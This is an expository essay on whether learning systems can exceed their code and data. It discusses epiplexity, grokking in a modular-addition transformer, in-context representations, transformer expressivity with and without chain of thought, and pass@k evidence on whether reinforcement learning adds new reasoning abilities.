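Neither bound takes running time into account. A printed table of logarithms contains nothing that doesn't follow from a short formula, but navigators bought such tables because they had no time to do the calculations at sea. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the same distinction. More computation can improve a program's access to the information in its inputs, but no procedure can extract more information than those inputs contain.

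Training a model on its own output doesn't always help. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the diversity of the original data. AlphaZero has a safeguard against this, because the rules determine who won each game, whatever the network predicted. Whether the result of a game counts as outside information depends on what we count as the program. The results come from outside if the program is only the network, but if it also includes the rules, nothing comes from outside and the improvement is due to computation alone.

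### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

To measure what AlphaZero gains, we need a definition of information that depends on how much time the observer has. For example, suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. In Shannon's theory, the output contains 256 bits of information, and an observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying all $2^{256}$ possibilities. An observer with a realistic amount of time can do no better than treat the output as a million random bits.

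Finzi and colleagues define two quantities for data $X$ and a time limit $T$. They consider every program $P$ that can calculate the probability of any possible data set, and generate samples, within the limit. They then choose the program that gives the shortest two-part description, which consists of the program followed by the data encoded with its help:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

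The length of the chosen program, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data. It measures the structure the observer can find. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the data is 1,000 tosses. A 20-bit program that treats heads and tails as equally likely needs another 1,000 bits to encode the tosses. A 40-bit program that gives heads a probability of 0.9 needs only about 469 more. If no other program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 40 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 469 bits.

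If secure pseudorandom generators exist, their output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A deterministic program could then greatly increase apparent randomness while producing almost nothing to learn. This leaves open whether a program can also increase structure.

### Estimating structure from training

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Storing every weight would greatly overstate this. Their simpler method, *prequential coding*, uses the network's *loss*, the number of bits needed to encode each new piece of data given the network's prediction. If $P_i$ is the network after $i$ training steps, $Z_i$ is the next piece of data and $P_M$ is the final network, the estimate is

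$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left(\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss is 5 bits for each of the first 1,000 pieces of data, 4 bits for each of the next 1,000, and 3 bits from then on. The estimate is then 2 × 1,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 3,000 bits. It is zero on random data, because the loss never falls, and small on very simple data, because the loss falls almost immediately.

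A badly tuned network also learns slowly, which can make the area larger even when the data has no extra structure. Finzi and colleagues therefore look for the settings that give the shortest total description. They also admit that the method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't yield an upper bound, and because it doesn't guarantee that the resulting description can be decoded within the time limit.

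Their more rigorous method, *requential coding*, trains a "student" network on samples generated by a "teacher" network. Describing the student only requires specifying which samples it received, which takes few bits when the two networks make similar predictions. The method is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the less rigorous one, and its estimates tended to be several times smaller, but the two usually ranked data sets in a similar order.

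Later work has improved the measurements. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports descriptions of about one bit per parameter for language models whose size and training data make the best use of a computing budget. At that rate, a description of a billion-parameter model takes about 125 megabytes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the area under the loss curve bounds a kind of description length, apart from a correction term. But the paper measures this length relative to the weights the training algorithm tends to produce, which isn't the same as program length.

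These numbers don't show what a network represents. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which proposes a related measure, states that "information absorbed" refers to better compression through prediction, not to meaning or internal representations.

### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues apply their measures to three claims that classical information theory seems to support: that deterministic processing cannot create information, that the order of the data doesn't affect how much information it contains, and that a model trained to predict data can at best copy the process that produced it.

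They tested the first claim with *elementary cellular automata*, the family of systems that includes Rule 110. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows eight combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. The researchers trained networks to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps, using three different rules:

| Rule | What happened to the loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
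|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not fall | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three generating programs are the same length and do the same amount of computation, but only Rule 54 produced data with much for a network to learn. Their Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this difference.

The second claim is true in Shannon's theory. For example, a learner might see two large primes and their product. If the primes come first, the product adds no information because the learner can calculate it. If the product comes first, it determines the primes, so the total information is the same. But factoring the product may be infeasible, in which case a learner with limited time has to treat the primes as largely random.

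To test how order affects structure, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games. Some networks saw the moves followed by the final position, and others saw the final position first. With little compute, the order made little difference. With more, putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, presumably because the network had to work out how the game could have reached that position. After further training, the two kinds of network did equally well on chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were better at judging which side was ahead.

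### More in the model than in its source

The third claim is closest to the old argument, since it implies that a trained model cannot contain a procedure that was missing from the source of its data. Finzi and colleagues use an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Someone who predicts the murderer's name at the end of a detective story must work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer and then invented the clues.

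One of their experiments has the same form. A *Markov chain* produces a sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the previous one. The researchers generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of these probabilities for eight symbols. They gave a network the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. The network could look up the probabilities it had, but it had to estimate the missing ones from what had followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. The program that generated the sequences did no such estimating. The network's final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that used both methods, and epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

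In a harder version, the network had to predict the result of four steps of Rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Five hidden cells leave $2^5 = 32$ possible starting states. Generating the data only requires applying the rule and hiding some cells, but predicting the result well requires working out which starting states fit the part of it already seen. The networks eventually reached the lowest possible loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Epiplexity also rose as more cells were hidden.

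These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a learner only copies its source, but they don't refute premise 3, because the network's design had to allow for the estimating procedure before training could produce it.

A longer program can also be worthwhile when computing time is short. Finzi and colleagues trained one kind of network to predict the result of 64 steps of Rule 54 directly, and another to write out every fourth step. At small computing budgets, the direct networks gave shorter total descriptions, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave shorter descriptions, and epiplexity dropped sharply. This is probably because the step-by-step networks had learned the simple rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly, while the direct networks relied on a larger collection of shortcuts. For example,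 some patterns under Rule 54 move steadily across the row, and a network can predict where they will go without simulating every step. The measurements fit this explanation but don't identify the shortcuts.

AlphaZero's network is plausibly a similar collection of shortcuts for a game that would take too long to solve with minimax. With unlimited computation, the shortcuts would be unnecessary.

Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no general limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they haven't proved it. They do prove that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This guarantee is weak, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. The generating process in their proof also stores a secret key much longer than the epiplexity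 they guarantee, so the theorem doesn't show that a program's output can have more epiplexity than the program's length.

Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code, which makes sense if the learner has time to run it. But knowing Rule 54's eight-bit rule is little help to a network that can't apply it 64 times. A learner without the simulator's code lacks a fact about the source. The Rule 54 network lacks only time, and so does AlphaZero, which is given the rules of its game.

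Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that more structure isn't necessarily more useful. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) finds that an approximation to epiplexity, which learners can be trained to increase directly, can favour spreading a representation's variation more evenly across many dimensions. This need not make the representation more useful.

### Which meanings of "beyond" the bounds rule out

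Strictly speaking, the bounds rule out none of the four meanings. If a program learns that a number is odd and guesses 5, its output goes beyond the data, because the data don't entail that the number is 5. The data processing inequality does rule out a program whose guesses contain, on average, more information about the number than its code and data do.

The bounds don't determine how much the programmer can foresee, because a short description of a strategy may not help anyone predict its moves. They also allow computation to make something usable in practice that wasn't before. For example, AlphaZero's training turned rules that are easy to state into a strategy that a computer can use during a game.

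The bound on description length doesn't limit which strings a program can express. A one-line program that prints whatever it receives can express every string, but the bound means it can't print a complex one unless somebody supplies the necessary bits. The dax program can't represent weight for a different reason, since "heavy" is a simple concept that would take only a few bits to add. So "no representation outside those the code defines" doesn't follow from "no more information out than in".

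## What a neural network's code fixes and what training creates

A neural network's code is mostly arithmetic. It specifies how many layers the network has, how each layer combines the numbers it receives, and how training adjusts the weights. It doesn't specify what any weight will help to represent.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a *transformer* small enough to analyze in detail. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a list of numbers for each symbol, or *token*, in its input, then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer first uses *attention* to mix numbers from other tokens' lists into each token's list, in proportions that depend on the tokens. It then transforms each list separately. The network in this study had one layer and about 226,000 weights,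 all random before training.

Every setting of the weights was available before training, so a defender of the old argument can reply that training created nothing. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are more than $2^{7{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and training only moves the network from one to another. This is Fodor's premise about fixed options, applied to numbers instead of concepts, and it is true of every network. But a setting is only a list of numbers, and whether it contains a representation depends on what the network does with them. Measures such as epiplexity can't show that, so someone has to examine how the network works internally.

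### A network that learned to add

The task was addition on a dial, like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three. This dial had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. On it, 100 plus 30 is 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

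The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network was adding:

1. It converts each number $n$ into the cosine and sine of an angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The *frequency* $k$ is the number of times the 113 numbers wind around a circle.
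2. It combines the results for the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to get the cosine and sine of the sum of their angles. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, then

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha \cos\beta + \cos\alpha \sin\beta$$

3. It uses a similar identity to give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.
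4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

The sum 100 + 30 is easiest to follow with $k = 1$, which puts the numbers in order around the circle once:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 318.6° | 0.750 | −0.662 |
| 30 | 95.6° | −0.097 | 0.995 |
| 17 | 54.2° | 0.586 | 0.811 |

The first identity gives 0.750 × (−0.097) − (−0.662) × 0.995 = 0.586, the cosine for 17. The second gives 0.811, the sine for 17. These match because the angles add up to 414.2°, which is the same direction as 54.2°, the angle for 17. With this frequency alone, the answer 17 scores 1, the highest possible, but 18 scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish the two reliably. If the network's five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

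The network looks up 128 numbers for each symbol in a table. Training adjusted the table until its entries traced circles, even though the code contains no sine or cosine. The rest of the layer learned to approximate the multiplications.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies, the network did slightly better than before. Replacing the network's scores with ones calculated from the formula reduced the error on the test pairs by about four-fifths. The network therefore depends on the circles to add, which makes them representations in the sense used here.

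The training rule helped because it included *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks any weight the network doesn't need to fit the training data. The circular method was already forming while the network still did badly on the test pairs, and the sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, grokking did not occur. The programmers therefore supplied an inductive bias, a preference for small weights, but they didn't specify a circular method.

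### What later work found

Other networks and tasks have produced other methods. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to further mathematical operations and notes that this use of frequencies is specific to addition on a dial. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that researchers have found networks without attention can add in ways that don't use the trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in an image-generating model that had learned to add from pictures, so the method isn't limited to transformers that read symbols.

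Multiplication on a dial puzzled researchers for longer. Networks that learned it seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which looked like a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the analysis, in which researchers had looked for the frequencies that suit addition. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a dial with seven positions, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$ (27, less three full turns). Adding the exponents gives $3^5$, which is 5 on this dial. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 after one full turn. Rearranging the numbers by exponent revealed a few clean frequencies.

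Programmers can also move part of the solution from the weights into the code. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks designed to skip the memorising phase, either by restricting the geometry of their representations or by forcing them to treat $a + b$ and $b + a$ alike. In NEO, the system that learned hidden arithmetic operations, Baek and colleagues had to choose the number of symbols in advance, without knowing how many operations there were, but they left the meaning of each symbol to training.

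The addition network meets some of the four meanings of "beyond". Its answers go beyond the data, since the training pairs leave $113^{8{,}939}$ ways to fill in the rest of the addition table. The circles went beyond what the programmers foresaw. Practical reach depends on the training rule, because the same network trained without weight decay could represent the general method but did not learn it. The network did not go beyond expressibility, because no amount of training can give it a symbol for 113 or a place to put a third number.

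The reply about settings is therefore correct about what the network can represent, but it misdescribes what training does. Training created a representation that the code already allowed, as it did with NETtalk's vowels.

### Structures learned from a prompt

After training, a language model's weights normally stay fixed, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes, change as it processes a prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, asked whether activations could take on a structure that appears only in the prompt.

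Researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Starting from one word, they moved repeatedly to a random neighbour and wrote down each word they reached. They gave this sequence to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, without describing the grid. The model had to predict a next word that was a neighbour of the current one. After about a thousand words, it assigned roughly 90 per cent of its probability to valid neighbours.

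Park and colleagues then averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough text, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. When the researchers arranged words in a ring instead, the points formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a late one, as the prompt required. Old associations sometimes persisted. When the prompt put the days of the week in a scrambled order, the two main directions still showed the usual week, and the new ring appeared only in the next two. The model nevertheless learned to predict the scrambled order.

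To track the process, the researchers added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. This total reached its minimum shortly before the predictions improved sharply. They concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to fit the grid and then uses them to predict.

ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, a model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Every pair of consecutive words in the sequence is a pair of neighbours, so copying in this way always gives a valid answer, and the model needs no map. Two kinds of *attention head*, the separate units that carry out attention, do this together. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads find what followed the current word last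 time. The post's experiments switched off some of the model's 1,024 heads:

| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Just under 0.60 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Park and colleagues had also considered copying, and found that the model's accuracy did not rise as it would if the model could copy a word perfectly after seeing it once or twice. But this result doesn't rule out copying that improves gradually.

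The grid in the plots may be a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each word with the one before it, always a neighbour on the grid. The grid remained when the induction heads were removed but disappeared when the previous-token heads were. A simulation in the post imitated the mixing by assigning random numbers to 16 points and adding to each the average of its neighbours. A grid appeared after one step. The post acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the model's grid takes so long to form, even though previous-token heads are active from the first words.

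In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the model both copies and infers structure. They alternated stretches of text from a grid and a ring that used the same words, and found the two shapes in separate sets of directions, whereas they expected copying to produce a single blend. They also calculated the average difference between the model's activations on grids and on rings. Adding this difference while the model read a ring moved its predictions about 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

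Some of their other evidence is weaker. They transplanted activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which made the model favour grid neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, so the activations may have carried answers copied from there. Their distance measure also rose slightly as the ring formed, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should have fallen. Copying clearly accounts for much of the model's behaviour, and whether the model also infers the layout is still open.

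A better test is whether a model can use the layout for another task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the grids in four openly available models. They added examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two places below it, and asked for the next match. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid reached only about 40 per cent. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call a pattern *inert* if researchers can detect it in the activations but it doesn't affect the response. By the definition used here, an inert pattern isn't a representation. So a grid in a plot isn't enough to show that a model has formed a new representation from its prompt.

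### What universal approximation promises

These experiments show what particular models do. Mathematicians have also proved what networks of a given design can and can't do with the best possible weights.

The best-known theorem seems to leave almost nothing out. In 1989 George Cybenko and others proved that networks with a single layer between input and output are *universal approximators*. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network of this kind stays within the margin. Suppose the function is $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Five units, each contributing one bend to a line, can follow the curve to within 0.01:

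$$x^2 \approx 0.2\max(0,x) + 0.4\max(0,x-0.2) + 0.4\max(0,x-0.4) + 0.4\max(0,x-0.6) + 0.4\max(0,x-0.8)$$

The theorem applies only within the chosen range. At $x = 10$, this network gives 17.2 instead of 100. A smaller margin of error also requires more units. The theorem sets no limit on their number, but anyone who writes code for a real network has to choose one. So although the family of networks as a whole can approximate every continuous function on the range as closely as desired, a network of any fixed size cannot do this for a great many of them.

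The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. For the addition network without weight decay, suitable weights existed, but training did not reach them. Universal approximation is a good reason to think neural networks aren't inherently confined to simple functions, but it is no evidence that a given network will learn a given function.

### Problems one pass cannot solve

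Language models read inputs of varying length, which exposes a different kind of limit. Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row, and a list gives the two cups to swap at each step. A person can find the final order by keeping track of the current one. There are only 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states could do it too, however long the list is.

A transformer that must answer immediately has no such running record. It processes the whole list at once, in a fixed number of layers. One method is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the layers can perform. Most complexity theorists believe that no method can handle lists of every length in the same number of rounds.

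*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the usual way to make this precise, which is to compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1). They may have more gates for longer inputs, but the number of layers stays the same. Computer scientists call the set of problems these circuits can solve $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

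*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, even with ideal weights. If the standard conjectures of complexity theory are true, such a transformer cannot track the cups, decide whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one point to another, or solve systems of linear equations.

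Nobody has proved the conjectures. The result also concerns a single network that must handle inputs of any length. Someone could build a transformer with enough layers for lists of up to 1,000 swaps, and it would fail only on longer ones. But if the conjectures hold, the code prevents a single network from handling lists of every length. More data or better training can't remove this limit, because no setting of the weights solves the problem.

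### Writing down intermediate steps

The limit is higher if the transformer can write down intermediate results. In a *chain of thought*, a language model produces tokens before its answer, and a simple loop adds each one to the input for the next pass. To solve the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after each swap. Each pass then only has to apply one swap to the last order written, which a fixed number of layers can do.

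Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds. Let $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ the problems that a transformer can solve with about $t$ intermediate tokens. For an input of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The left side means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by generating one token per step. The right side means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps, where the tilde allows for some smaller factors. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) still starts from these bounds.

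| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, with no known example of a problem where it helps |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that is itself limited by a fixed power of $n$ |

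The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains that transformers of this kind are equivalent to Turing machines if there is no limit on the number of tokens.

In the proof, each token records what the Turing machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To determine what a square of the tape now contains, the transformer retrieves what the machine wrote on its last visit there. This requires matching tape positions across tokens, but attention produces averages, so position 6 appears as 6/10 at the tenth token and as 6/20 at the twentieth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by storing a second number, 1/10 or 1/20, beside each fraction. The pairs (0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.05) both have the ratio 6 to 1, which the transformer can use to match them.

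The proof idealises attention, slightly changes the standard design, and lets the precision of the arithmetic grow slowly with the length of the text. The general point doesn't require growing precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and others in which a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers uses a chain of thought to solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers. Real models also have a maximum text length (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example), which limits how long the chain of thought can be.

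Somebody had to write the loop that feeds the tokens back, and that loop is part of the larger program's code. But it is only a few lines long and contains nothing about cups, streets or equations. The same network, with the same number of weights, can have a narrow limit when it answers in one pass and the limits of a universal machine when it can write and reread notes, so we can't determine a system's limits from its network alone. Notes still don't supply missing input, and neither does a universal language.

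Being able to write out intermediate steps also doesn't ensure that a model will use them well. Lepori and colleagues gave their word-matching task to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models, all from 2025, which write long chains of thought before answering. Some did fairly well when the words formed a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes when the prompt listed the coordinates. Without written reasoning, Pro consistently did worse, but Flash sometimes did much better.

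## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the model it starts from

Language models that write long chains of thought get much of their skill from *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and reward. The training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Researchers disagree about whether rewards give the model new abilities or only make it use its existing ones more reliably. Experiments can test the second view, which resembles the old argument's premise about reweighting.

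In most of these experiments, a program determines the reward by comparing an answer with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then calculates a score for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

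If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This seems to favour the sceptics, since rewards can only strengthen what the model has already produced. But practice on other problems can still change what it writes on this one, because all problems share the same weights.

### Success in many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is $s$, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success is

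$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So a low score on the first attempt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model very good at one but almost unable to solve the other:

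| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 90% | 0.001% | 45% | 50% |

Increasing $k$ indefinitely doesn't settle the dispute. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's standard design gives every possible token some probability, and therefore every finite answer too, so the rule that a zero prior stays zero doesn't apply. Even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. With 100,000 possible tokens, it would produce a particular 200-token proof about once in $10^{1000}$ attempts. The dispute is therefore about what a model can produce in a practical number of attempts, and researchers have to choose that number.

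(Some sampling settings do create zeros by discarding the least likely tokens at each step. Anyone can remove these zeros by changing the setting, without any training.)

A finite number of failures also leaves some doubt. If a model fails 256 times in a row, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its chance of success on each attempt is below about 1.2 per cent.

### Starting models that overtake trained ones

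Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for the sceptical view. They compared models trained with verifiable rewards to the models that training had started from:

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six, including the school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of AIME 2024 |
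| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Three, including LiveCodeBench |
| Problems with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a training run of Yue and colleagues' own, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

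With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same for programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass all the tests.

They went further and claimed that all of the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. To test this, they measured the probability that the starting model assigned to a trained model's solutions, and found it was close to the probability of the starting model's own more typical solutions. But this comparison used only two AIME problems, so it is weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning. The results at large $k$ are much stronger evidence.

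Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It clearly outperformed its starting model at every $k$. This is not very surprising, because a worked solution contains far more information than a mark of right or wrong, which supplies at most one bit.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome. *ProRL* (2025), a paper by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning, particularly in areas that its earlier training covered poorly.

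In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a model in this series. They started with a model of 1.5 billion weights and trained it on about 136,000 tasks in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight stages and about 16,000 hours of processor time. Long training tends to make a model's answers too similar, which leaves few differences for rewards to reinforce. To prevent this, they sampled answers with extra randomness and penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy. They occasionally replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model so that the model could keep changing.

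Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 per cent in maths, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on puzzles came only from better formatting, because the starting model had failed easy ones by putting its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. Single-attempt scores also can't show whether the model gained new abilities.

Wu and colleagues tested two models from the ProRL series, allowing thousands of attempts per question on most of the tests. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so this was not a hostile review. The second model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. The second model and its starting model both solved another 2,388. The six other trained models in the study also lost more questions than they gained.

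Results varied a lot between puzzles:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On three other puzzles, including a larger graph-colouring task, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

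Some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, it will solve that question in only about 63 per cent of runs of that length. Comparing two such runs of the same model would therefore also show some gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 48 gains against 175 losses.

Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems and the first ProRL model solved 25. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may look only at the final answer. They also found that the starting model's answers were more varied, which gives it more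 chances to guess the right number. Some of its lead on such tests may therefore come from lucky guesses, though guessing can't easily explain the similar results that Yue and colleagues found for programming.

### Learning to combine functions

Nobody outside the companies that build large models knows exactly what data those models were trained on, so it's hard to be sure that a skill is new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided much of this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, one function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes", and another reverses a string, so applying both to "tihess" gives "sehit".

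In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned what each function does. Yuan and colleagues collected its correct answers while the prompt showed the function's code, then trained it to give these answers without seeing the code. In the second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that they had held back from that stage:

| Second stage | Combinations of two functions | Combinations of three |
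|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Rewards on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Rewards on pairs therefore improved performance on combinations longer than any in the second stage. The advantage grew with more attempts. On combinations of five functions, a model rewarded on both single functions and pairs led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite trend, in which the trained models' lead disappeared as the number of attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues saw that trend too, but only on the easy problems.

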